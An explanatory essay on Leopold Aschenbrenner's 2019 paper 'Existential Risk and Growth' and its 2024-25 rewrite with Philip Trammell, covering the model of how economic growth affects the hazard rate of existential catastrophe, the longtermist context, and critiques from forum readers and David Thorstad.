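# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth" and his early longtermist views

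## The question the paper asked and the longtermism behind it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) is an economic theory paper on whether getting richer makes humanity more or less likely to destroy itself. Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, wrote it partly for longtermists, who believe that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who supervised the first draft, has since rewritten it with him.

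Should someone who cares most about the distant future want less economic growth? Growth comes from new technology, which has also given people nuclear weapons and the beginnings of an ability to engineer pandemics. Someone who cares mainly about the living might accept that risk in exchange for prosperity. Someone who cares most about the distant future has more trouble accepting it, because delaying prosperity by a century would lose very little of what is possible over a million years, while extinction would lose all of it.

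Aschenbrenner argues that, under moderate assumptions, faster growth raises existential risk for a time but lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, because richer people become willing to pay for safety sooner. Halting growth would leave humanity facing its existing dangers every year until one of them struck.

### Counting the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth*, in the 2024 rewrite by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. The 2019 draft defines catastrophe a little more loosely and includes, for example, a war that permanently returns humanity to the Stone Age, but its mathematics treats every such event as welfare falling to zero forever. Aschenbrenner expressly excludes a gradual, irreversible spread of authoritarian rule.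 He also excludes natural dangers because they are small by comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts their risk below one in 870,000 a year.

The hazard rate is the probability per year of a man-made existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, or the area under its curve. The survival probability is the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens, and it equals e (about 2.718) raised to minus the cumulative risk.

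Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, a benchmark that Aschenbrenner borrows from the economics of climate change. Over 1,000 years the risk adds up to 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the chance of getting through is e to the power of minus 1, about 37%. Over 10,000 years the sum is 10 and the chance is roughly one in 22,000. Now suppose the rate starts at the same 0.1% but halves every century. The sum over all future time is then only about 0.14, which leaves an 87% chance that the catastrophe never comes. For a longtermist, then, today's hazard rate matters less than whether the rate will eventually fall, and fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite. (A rate that shrinks only in proportion to 1 over the number of years elapsed still adds up without limit.)

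Half of the case against stagnation follows from this arithmetic alone. If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually. The weak point is the assumption that the rate would stay constant after the world stopped inventing things.

### The time of perils and the Kuznets curve

The hope that existential risk will fall is older than the paper. In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", a temporary period of unusually high risk, after which risk falls towards zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and may spread through the galaxy.

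Neither passage gives much reason to expect the danger to pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede this, crediting the philosopher David Thorstad with the complaint that people mostly assert the time of perils without defending it. Anyone who thinks technology has been raising the hazard rate for a century needs to explain why the rate would fall as technology advances further.

Aschenbrenner found his account in the economics of pollution. The "environmental Kuznets curve" is the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops, in the shape of an upside-down U. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had proposed the same shape for income inequality. In 1998 Nancy Stokey developed a theory of why pollution might follow this path. Poor people gain a lot from extra consumption and put up with the pollution that comes with it. As they get richer, each further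 unit of consumption adds less to their welfare. Pollution starts to fall only if this benefit shrinks quickly enough that they would rather give up some consumption for cleaner air.

In what Aschenbrenner calls the existential-risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate, rather than smoke, rises and then falls as incomes grow. On this view, humanity is rich enough to have built the means of its own destruction but still too poor to care enough about removing them. The time of perils ends because people value safety more as they get richer, even if they become no wiser.

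The analogy with pollution is loose, as Aschenbrenner admits. An existential catastrophe ends life rather than making it gradually worse, as pollution does. Economists can also measure pollution in many countries over a few decades, whereas the existential-risk curve would take hundreds or thousands of years to trace, and there is only one world to observe. Over the few centuries around the present, an observer would probably see only rising risk. Aschenbrenner calls this a reason for caution, since nobody can easily test the prediction. The pollution literature provides a mechanism that economists already find reasonable, but not evidence that the hazard rate will eventually fall.

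### What Aschenbrenner took from Charles Jones

The most direct influence on the paper is Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford who works on long-run growth. A featured post on Aschenbrenner's website is about his favourite Jones papers, which he describes as some of the most beautiful theory on the subject. He took from Jones a model of growth, in which a larger population contains more researchers, who find more ideas, which everyone can then use. He also took an argument about the value of life.

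Robert Hall and Jones made that argument in a 2007 paper on health spending. A person can spend money on living better this year or on living longer. Spending on this year has diminishing returns, but extra years don't lose value in the same way, because the first money spent in each new year buys the most valuable consumption. So as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

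The effect can be strong. Economists use a number, gamma, for how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If gamma is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Aschenbrenner illustrates the present day with a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, or four times annual consumption. If that person's consumption doubles to $40,000 and gamma is 2, the paper's formula puts the value of a year of life at nine times annual consumption, or $360,000. The person is then willing to pay four and a half times as much for survival as before.

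In 2016 Jones put this reasoning into a model of a whole economy, in which researchers can work on ordinary or life-saving technologies. If the returns to consumption diminish strongly enough, society shifts researchers towards saving lives and accepts slower growth. Aschenbrenner kept this structure but changed what people die of. In Jones's model mortality depends only on life-saving goods, whereas in Aschenbrenner's, consumption raises the hazard rate and safety spending lowers it. He also made the hazard depend on world totals rather than amounts per person, reasoning that a nuclear winter depends on how many warheads exist. A bigger economy can therefore be more dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the two models and says they differ in that Aschenbrenner's allows for growth to be bad.

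Jones has since applied the value-of-life reasoning to existential risk himself, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. This calculation counts only people now alive. The same is true of the society in Aschenbrenner's model, whose members discount the future and give no special weight to later generations. Aschenbrenner works out what this impatient public would choose, and takes a longtermist view only when he judges the result by the probability of survival.

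### From summer project to rewrite

Aschenbrenner wrote the paper as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks, with further support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. The draft is dated 2 September 2019 and labelled "preliminary". The next day, Aschenbrenner asked readers for feedback in a post on the movement's online forum, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which later won a forum prize. Outside the movement, the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the abstract in *Existential risk and growth*, a post on Marginal Revolution, with the comment "Bravo!"

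The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford for philosophers and economists, published the paper the following year as its Working Paper 6-2020. The 2019 abstract had ended with a warning that humanity may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe if risk climbs steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields much less for the same effort. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) leaves that sentence out and ends the abstract with the harm that even a short stagnation could do.

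The warning was serious, because in the body of the 2019 draft Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" on the available estimates. He sets it aside because he thinks a milder case is likelier, and because no choice about growth would affect survival in a doomed world. The second reason is sensible for deciding where to direct effort, but it has no bearing on how likely doom is. The 2020 abstract still says that the result holds "with moderate parameters", but doesn't explain what happens without them.

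The rewrite, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in that order, appeared as the institute's Working Paper 13-2024. They thank Danny Bressler, Lennart Stern and Michael Wiebe for suggesting the idea. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), in the version dated 23 December 2025, has a new abstract and a model that differs a good deal from the 2019 one. Revisions continued into January 2026.

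### Stagnation as the danger

In October 2020 Aschenbrenner put the argument to general readers in "Securing Posterity", an essay for the second issue of the online magazine Works in Progress. The essay is bolder than the draft paper, which hedges about parameters. In his introduction to the essay, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he quotes its central claim without qualification: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He reasons that poor people cannot look much beyond their own livelihoods, but as they grow richer they start to care about the environment and threats to life, and they invest in protection.

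The more unusual claim comes near the end, in a passage that a 2020 blog post, *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice*, reproduces at length. Longtermists were trying to persuade people to care more about the far future. In economic terms, this means lowering their discount rate, the rate at which they value welfare less because it comes later. Aschenbrenner calculates that doubling people's consumption might raise their concern about existential catastrophe as much as cutting that rate from 2% to 1.4% would. At 2%, welfare about 35 years away counts for half as much as welfare today, while at 1.4% it takes about 50 years to fall by half. Making people richer could therefore partly replace persuading them. He suggests the argument might even favour spending on poverty over spending on safety.

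The 1.4% figure depends on the value of gamma. It matches the row of a table in the 2019 draft where gamma is 1.5, a value Aschenbrenner chose as reasonable for illustration and did not estimate. With gamma at 1.1, doubling consumption is worth only a cut from 2% to 1.87%, which is almost nothing. With gamma at 2 it is worth a cut to 1%, and with gamma at 4 a cut to 0.25%. The table also compares effects without comparing costs. Doubling the consumption of everyone on Earth would cost vastly more than a campaign of books and lectures, so a donor cannot tell from even a favourable row which to fund.

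Aschenbrenner also worried that the longtermists' approach might backfire. In his model, faster growth raises the risk for people now alive but makes their descendants safer. If a campaign makes an impatient public more afraid of catastrophe without making it more patient, that public may choose to slow growth, which would protect it but put its descendants at greater risk. He granted that people concerned about existential risk were not asking for this, but he feared they might encourage a culture of more safety bureaucracy and less invention, which he blamed for the US Food and Drug Administration's failures early in the coronavirus pandemic.

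Most longtermists put less emphasis on economic growth. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a rule called "maxipok", which global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, summarises as maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In practice, people took this to mean working directly on the dangers, through biosecurity or AI safety research, and treated the overall speed of the economy as a side issue. In a forum thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader replied to the essay that most people worried about these risks want to raise the share of resources that goes to safety, and that they can do so without slowing growth.

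The paper gives that reply considerable support. Aschenbrenner writes in the draft that if humanity is in a time of perils and spends almost nothing on safety, people who work on safety now have extraordinary leverage. He ends the draft by leaving the comparison between growth policy and direct safety work to future research; the confident preference for growth appears in the magazine essay. When a forum reader suggested that safety spending was probably the better investment at present, Aschenbrenner agreed that it could well be, and said he did not know which intervention was most effective. His case for growth was that a year of slightly faster growth leaves people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety, in every year that follows.

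The paper fits a wider outlook that Aschenbrenner set out at about the same time in *Burkean Longtermism*, where he separates himself from friends he calls "hardcore longtermists". The essay is undated, but *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023) places it a couple of years earlier. Aschenbrenner co-wrote parts of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, but he distrusts grand plans to steer the future because, he argues, a medieval longtermist would have wanted to spread Christianity by the sword. Following the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, he would rather rely on inherited institutions and on forces with a long record of doing good. His main example is economic growth. He cares more about whether growth continues at all than about whether it is 2% or 2.1%, because stagnation has been the historical norm.

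Falling birth rates alarm him for the same reason. This closely matches the 2019 model, in which economic growth eventually stops if the population stops growing. The other major threat in the essay is authoritarian China, which Aschenbrenner warns may pose an existential challenge like Nazism and Stalinism once did. The model does not include this threat, and his 2019 definition of catastrophe left out lasting tyranny.

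## How the model makes risk rise and fall, and what faster growth does

### Workers, scientists and a formula for risk

Everyone in Aschenbrenner's 2019 model works in one of two sectors. The consumption sector makes the things people enjoy. The safety sector makes goods that lower the risk of catastrophe, such as locks that prevent accidental nuclear launches or equipment that keeps an engineered virus inside the laboratory. Each sector has workers, who produce its goods, and scientists, who find ideas that make those workers more productive.

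Because ideas get harder to find, the world needs more and more scientists, and therefore more people, to keep ideas growing at a steady percentage. Three parameters determine how much growth a rising population brings: α (how much ideas raise output), λ (how much extra scientists add to discovery) and φ (how much earlier ideas help or hinder later ones). They combine as αλ/(1 − φ). If this equals 1, a population that grows at 1% a year eventually gets 1% richer per person each year.

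A single planner, who is as impatient as the public, decides how many people become scientists and how to divide both scientists and workers between the sectors. This is an assumption, not a description of how the world works. The planner's choices affect survival through one formula:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the world's total consumption and H its total output of safety goods. The exponents ε and β (epsilon and beta) measure how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the risk.

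In his simulation, Aschenbrenner sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3. Doubling consumption alone multiplies the hazard rate by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32%, while doubling safety goods alone cuts it by about 19%. The world needs about 2.5 times as many safety goods to cancel out a doubling of consumption. Doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 7%. This is the scale effect, which Aschenbrenner measures as ε − β. It is small, since consumption and safety goods would have to grow together about a thousandfold to double the hazard rate.

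Aschenbrenner explains why consumption should raise the risk and safety should lower it, but he doesn't argue for this exact formula. It has at least one odd consequence, an infinite hazard rate when H is zero. A few centuries ago, people spent almost nothing on preventing man-made extinction, yet they faced very little danger of it.

### Three regimes

If the planner keeps the same share of people in safety forever, consumption and safety grow in step, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If ε is below β, growth alone makes the world safer. The hazard rate shrinks exponentially, so the cumulative risk stays finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If the two are equal, the hazard rate stays constant and eventual catastrophe is certain. If ε is above β, the hazard rate rises without limit. With the simulation's exponents, and with total output in both sectors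 growing at 2% a year, it would double about every 350 years.

When ε is only moderately above β, the planner can escape this by moving workers into safety. At the point in the simulation that represents today, about 95% of workers make consumption goods. If the planner raised the share in safety from 5% to 10%, safety output would double, consumption would fall by about 5%, and the hazard rate would drop by about a fifth. That is enough to offset three doublings of the whole economy, or roughly a century of growth at 2% a year. But the planner can't keep doubling the share in safety, because three more doublings would bring it to 80%. From then on, safety output grows faster than consumption mainly because the planner slows consumption growth by shrinking the share of workers in consumption towards zero.

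A reader of Aschenbrenner's forum post asked how consumption could keep growing if almost nobody was producing consumption goods. Aschenbrenner replied that consumption technology improves fast enough to make up for the shrinking share of people producing them. The number of scientists working on that technology also keeps rising, because the population is growing.

Whether the planner moves people into safety work quickly enough depends on gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If gamma is 1 or less, the planner still moves people, but too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite, so catastrophe is certain. If gamma is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and survival is possible.

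In the third regime ε is so far above β that nothing works. Aschenbrenner puts the threshold at

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

The left side measures how fast a growing population adds to the danger, and the right side measures the research payoff. Above the threshold, population growth raises the hazard rate faster than new safety ideas can lower it, even if almost everyone works on safety. Halting population growth would help only temporarily, because safety research would stall too and the hazard rate would stay high. The planner could keep cutting consumption per person, but eventually people would be so miserable that they would prefer death.

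### Which regime is the real one?

The evidence on whether ε is above β is thin. World output has grown many times over in the past century, and the danger from technology seems to have grown as well. Aschenbrenner cites the Doomsday Clock, which reflects the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' opinion of how close humanity is to disaster. He could not find good data on safety spending, but he reasons that people spent almost nothing on it a century or two ago, so its share of output has probably risen. If the risk and that share both rose, the formula implies that ε is above β.

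The inference is reasonable if the formula is right and its exponents never change. But the clock's setting is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the whole argument relies on a single period of history.

It is even harder to tell the moderate regime from the hopeless one. Aschenbrenner takes a plausible range for the research payoff, from 1/2 to 2, from Charles Jones and Paul Romer. With a payoff of 2, catastrophe is certain only if ε is at least three times β, but with a payoff of 1/2, ε need only be one and a half times β. He thinks the low end may be more realistic, because later studies found that research yields less and less for the same effort, so he calls the hopeless regime "surprisingly possible".

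Aschenbrenner's own simulation is close to the point where catastrophe becomes certain. In it, ε is one and a third times β, and with a research payoff of 1/2, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.26 would make catastrophe certain. Nobody has measured β, let alone precisely enough to distinguish those two values.

Aschenbrenner sets this regime aside partly because no choice about growth could change whether humanity survives forever. A reader on the forum objected that a doomed civilisation might still last for tens of millions of years, in which case postponing the end would be very valuable. Aschenbrenner said he wanted to think more about such cases. He added that if economies will grow differently at some later stage, what matters is the chance of reaching that stage, and this could change his conclusions.

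### Why getting richer bends the curve

In the moderate regime, the outcome depends on people wanting more safety as they get richer. Aschenbrenner measures this by the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. As people get richer, this multiple grows without limit if gamma is above 1, but levels off if gamma is below 1. At 0.5, for instance, a year of life is never worth more than about two years' consumption. Most studies of how people invest and work put gamma above 1, so he treats that as the realistic case.

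The planner must decide which sector gets one more worker. A worker in the safety sector reduces the chance of losing everything that people expect to enjoy in future. This benefit grows with the hazard rate and the value of life. A worker in the consumption sector adds some enjoyment but also some danger. When people are poor and the hazard rate is low, the danger matters little, so the planner puts nearly everyone into consumption. The economy grows, and the scale effect raises the hazard rate.

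As people get richer they have more to lose, so the danger from extra consumption offsets more of the enjoyment, until the two almost cancel out. The planner won't raise consumption past the point where more would do net harm, which caps the product of the hazard rate and the value of life. Once this product is close to its cap, the hazard rate has to fall as fast as the value of life rises. With gamma at 1.5, each doubling of consumption per person then raises the value of life by about 41% and cuts the hazard rate by about 29%.

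Risk rises and then falls in the model even if nobody cares about distant generations. A more impatient planner values future years less, and so accepts more risk at any given level of wealth. But the rate at which risk eventually declines depends on gamma and the growth of consumption, and impatience affects neither.

### The simulated curve

Aschenbrenner simulated the model to see what happens between now and the distant future. He set gamma to 1.5, time preference to 2% a year and population growth to 1% a year. He then chose the remaining parameters so that, in the year representing today, the hazard rate would be about 0.1%, consumption per person would be growing at about 1%, and a year of life would be worth four times annual consumption. He describes these as reasonable values for illustration, not estimates, and reports that other values produce curves of the same general shape.

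His graphs cover 1,600 years, with today at year 600. The hazard rate starts low, is much higher today, and keeps rising for a long time before it falls. The planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later. Consumption growth slows as safety growth picks up.

The eventual decline is slow too. With these inputs, the draft's formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually halves about every 250 years if the research payoff is 2, and about every 2,500 years if it is 1/2. So even within the moderate regime, the range that Aschenbrenner considers plausible includes very different rates of decline.

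In the model, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is 19.3%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.645. This result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1%. Halving the whole risk curve would raise the survival probability to about 44%, and doubling it would lower the probability to under 4%.

A stagnant world stuck at today's hazard rate of 0.1% would take about 1,645 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing world ever faces. After that, the stagnant world is certainly worse off, because its risk keeps accumulating. The case against stagnation is therefore strong over a million years, but it barely applies to the next few centuries, when growth makes the simulated world more dangerous.

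### Speeding up growth

Aschenbrenner next lets the population grow at 2% instead of 1% for 30 years, starting around today, which makes it permanently about a third larger than it would have been. He means this to stand for any lasting boost to the economy, such as better education or more people in work. At first the hazard rate rises faster than it would have without the boost. Someone looking at the data, even hundreds of years later, would conclude that the boost had made the world more dangerous. But because the boost makes people richer, they shift resources to safety sooner, and the hazard rate starts falling earlier. The survival probability rises from 19.3% to 20.8%.

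Faster growth can raise the hazard rate for a time and still lower the cumulative risk. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the world must pass through a century with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and then a century at 0.2% a year before it becomes perfectly safe. The cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If growth doubles in speed, each stage lasts 50 years and the cumulative risk falls to 0.15, even though people living in the second half of the first century face twice the hazard rate they otherwise would have. In their 2024 rewrite, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a sudden jump in technology as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve.

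In the simulation, the 30-year boost cuts cumulative risk from about 1.645 to about 1.570, a reduction equal to 75 years of risk at today's hazard rate.

Some readers of Aschenbrenner's forum post had trouble with this. One expected faster growth to make the risk curve taller as well as narrower, leaving the area under it about the same. He compared the question to whether to walk or run through rain: running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but not if the drops are hanging still. The 2019 formula is like the falling rain, because the danger at each moment depends on what the world is producing then, so spending less time at a dangerous level of output reduces the total risk.

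The same reader asked why the graphs ran for centuries when most people who worry about AI think in terms of 20 to 100 years. Over the first hundred years, the boost to growth only adds risk. Another commenter answered that different parameters could shorten the whole curve to decades, but agreed that if AI settles humanity's fate within the next 50 to 100 years, the later benefits never arrive. The objection is serious because all of the gain from faster growth comes late, and people have to survive the extra danger first.

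### Booms that don't last

The gain also depends on the extra growth being permanent. In a second experiment, Aschenbrenner lets the population grow at 2% for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, so that it ends up the same size as it would have been anyway. The hazard rate rises above its old path for a while and then returns to it. People are no richer in the long run, so they don't spend more on safety, and nothing offsets the extra danger during the boom. The survival probability falls by about 0.17 percentage points, the equivalent of roughly nine more years at today's hazard rate.

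Conversely, a slump followed by a full recovery raises the survival probability. Aschenbrenner takes the result of the temporary boom as further evidence that stagnation is harmful, because growth stops in the second half of that scenario. But there the boom raises the hazard rate and the stagnation brings it back down to its old path. His warning that even a short stagnation could be disastrous therefore applies only if the world never makes up the lost growth. Aschenbrenner repeats the warning without this condition in the abstract of the 2020 version, which gives no simulation figures.

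A recession that the economy fully recovers from and a permanent loss of output look the same while they are happening. Using the model to judge a policy would require knowing in advance which of the two the policy would cause.

### Growth against patience

In Aschenbrenner's comparison of growth with patience, which he later used in "Securing Posterity", the planner's concern for safety is roughly the value of life, as a multiple of consumption, divided by the rate of time preference. Doubling consumption multiplies the value of life by about 2^(gamma − 1), which is about 1.41 when gamma is 1.5. For patience to increase concern for safety by the same factor, the rate of time preference would have to be divided by 1.41, which takes it from 2% to 1.41%.

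The rule is accurate only when people are rich enough to value life very highly. At the point in the simulation that represents today, doubling consumption would raise the value of life by about 62%, from 4 to about 6.5 times annual consumption. Aschenbrenner concludes that his table understates the case for growth over patience. He also argues that patience matters less at lower incomes, but this comes from a sign error. When he rearranges his equation for the value of life, he adds its growth rate to time preference instead of subtracting it. With the sign corrected, patience matters slightly more while the value of life is rising. The error does not affect his long-run results, because that growth rate falls to zero.

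A larger difficulty is that consumption will double anyway, in about 70 years if it grows at 1% a year. Permanently raising growth to 1.1% would bring the doubling forward by only about six years, whereas people who became more patient would want more safety immediately.

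## Objections to the model and the rewritten version

### The first readers

Effective altruists welcomed the draft. Commenting on Aschenbrenner's forum post in September 2019, Max Daniel called it one of the most exciting pieces of research in years, and Trammell found it "super exciting and useful". Benjamin Todd also praised it, though he had only skimmed it. Daniel noted that he had helped to organise Aschenbrenner's fellowship, and Trammell that he had supervised the work. Trammell also suggested extensions, including a comparison of growth with better international coordination, and a model in which growth doesn't depend on a rising population. The rewrite includes such a model but not the comparison.

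Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in November 2020 that he was glad someone had worked through the details of a simple model, but that it probably shouldn't influence anyone's beliefs very much. He was persuaded by Carl Shulman's objection that a model with a single planner leaves out rivalry between states. His comment drew more votes than the comments by Daniel, Trammell and Todd combined.

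Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin examined the paper in three forum posts, ending with *Existential Risk and Growth deep dive 3*. Snodin, who wrote the critique, thought some common objections were weak but some less common ones were strong. In December 2025, Tyler Cowen posted the abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's new version with the comment "Self-recommending", a compliment to the authors more than an assessment of their argument.

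### Does consumption cause the danger?

The philosopher David Thorstad came to the model through his argument, in *High risk, low reward*, that people who think existential risk is high should, across a range of assumptions, value reducing it less. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% in every century, forever. A civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk gains 20% of five centuries, which is one century. If the risk is 1% per century, a civilisation that survives this one can expect to last 100 centuries, and the gain is 1% of that, again one century. For the gain to be astronomical, the risk has to fall steeply and stay low, as it does after a time of perils.

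According to a forum digest, *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but rejects it. In the 2019 model, consumption drives the risk, but Thorstad says that in practice the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The risk from an engineered virus, for example, depends on whether somebody knows how to make it, and hardly at all on how many cars people buy, so people who grow rich and decide to consume less may not become much safer.

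Holness-Tofts had offered a defence in the comments on Aschenbrenner's post. He argued that ideas are harmless in themselves and that the danger comes from what people do with them. Understanding synthetic biology kills nobody, for example, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might. He conceded that AI could be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

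In their rewrite, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make technology itself dangerous. The December 2024 text has no workers, scientists or separate safety sector. Technology, A, simply grows at a steady rate, and the planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

If x is 1, people consume everything they can. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of that consumption for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or banning risky ways of producing goods.

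The symbols α and β have changed meaning since 2019. Now α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to x. The meaning of γ is unchanged, and survival is still possible only if γ is above 1.

In the new simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming all they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level instead, x halves, which on its own would cut the hazard rate to a quarter. Together the two changes halve it. Holding consumption steady as technology improves lowers the hazard rate whenever β is greater than α, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise, they argue, only a collapse of consumption to zero could prevent catastrophe, and the speed of growth would make no difference. So they now exclude the hopeless regime of the 2019 model by assumption.

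Aschenbrenner and Trammell believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. I think it answers about half of it. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, but the rate still falls only because people give up consumption for safety, and the model assumes this works at every level of technology. If somebody discovers something so dangerous that no feasible sacrifice can contain it, being rich won't help. The sacrifices in the model are also enormous. With the simulation's values, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume eventually halves about every 58 years, so after four centuries they would be giving up more than 99% of what they could consume. Their consumption would still grow by about 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than that share shrinks.

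### Adding up risk by technology instead of time

The main step in the rewrite doesn't depend on the planner at all. Cumulative risk is normally a sum over years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up over levels of technology instead:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. If technology advances twice as fast through some stretch, the risk from that stretch halves.

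If the hazard rate adds up to a finite total over time, any acceleration along the same path lowers that total. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration changes nothing, although a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite. In either case, stagnation still leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

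This arithmetic gives no reason to think the total is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, without a policy response, speeding up growth means acting in the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. Including a planner in the model gives a reason to think the total is finite. It also adds to the benefit of acceleration, because a planner who expects faster growth values the future more and so may accept more sacrifices now.

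Continued growth may not be enough for survival. If technology grew as a power of time (such as t² or t³) instead of exponentially, its percentage growth rate would gradually fall toward zero. With the simulation's values, survival would then be possible only if the power were above 5. And if gamma is below 1, so that catastrophe is certain, faster growth can make it happen sooner. A stagnant world with primitive technology might last much longer than a growing one.

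The new simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and today is year 75. Like the 2019 simulation, it puts today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, but the danger peaks much sooner, about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, compared with 19.3% in the 2019 simulation. The higher figure doesn't reflect new evidence about the world, and the authors chose the new parameters partly to make the graph clear.

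They then let technology jump ahead by ten years, which at 2% growth makes it about 22% more advanced. The hazard rate immediately rises by about 22% too. But the world skips ten years in which it would have accumulated about 0.011 of risk, so the survival probability rises by about 1.1%, or 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain from a very large change. A world growing at 2.2% instead of 2% would need a century to get ten years ahead.

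The simulated planner makes no sacrifices for safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing, and say that a slightly different formula would let safety efforts and risk rise together. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, but think the true sacrifice was much larger, since regulation also reduces people's consumption.

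### When discovery is the danger

Adding up risk by technology level favours speed because it treats the danger as a state risk, which comes from having a given level of technology. The forum entry *State vs step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. Transition risk, which the entry calls step risk, comes from moving to a new technology and doesn't necessarily depend on how long the move takes.

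Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, Issa Rice used the urn to suggest that drawing faster just means reaching the same black ball sooner. If people stopped drawing for a thousand years, the hazard rate should fall to almost nothing, but in Aschenbrenner's model it would stay the same.

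Rice started from Ord's estimate of about 19% for the man-made risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Leaving out future AI, unforeseen technologies and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, Rice got between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell agreed that the model was too simple, because "experiments that might go wrong" add to the danger. But he pointed out that most of Ord's figure came from technologies that people would develop later in the century. Trammell guessed that if the present risk is 1% per century, most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. At that rate a stagnant world would have an even chance of lasting about 8,700 years. That is a very short time to a longtermist, but long enough that a pause of a few decades would add little risk, and could be worthwhile if it made the next discovery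 safer.

In the rewrite, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If progress doubles in speed, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the world spends half as long at each level. The risk from crossing that level is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1):

| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | risk falls by about 29% |
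| 1 | no change |
| 2 | risk doubles |

The urn corresponds to a ζ of 1 if each draw is equally dangerous no matter how many people draw at once. Jones used this case in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model and in his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma". Whenever ζ is above zero and all the risk is of this kind, stopping completely is safest.

The case for acceleration is stronger if a planner responds to risk. Once people start making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before that point, ζ has to be below 1. In the simulation, today comes before that point, so the limit is still 1.

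The generous condition also relies on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

In the 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration is itself sufficiently dangerous. By December 2025 they had restated this conclusion, writing in a new abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth up to that rate allows more consumption and less cumulative risk, but growth beyond it increases the risk.

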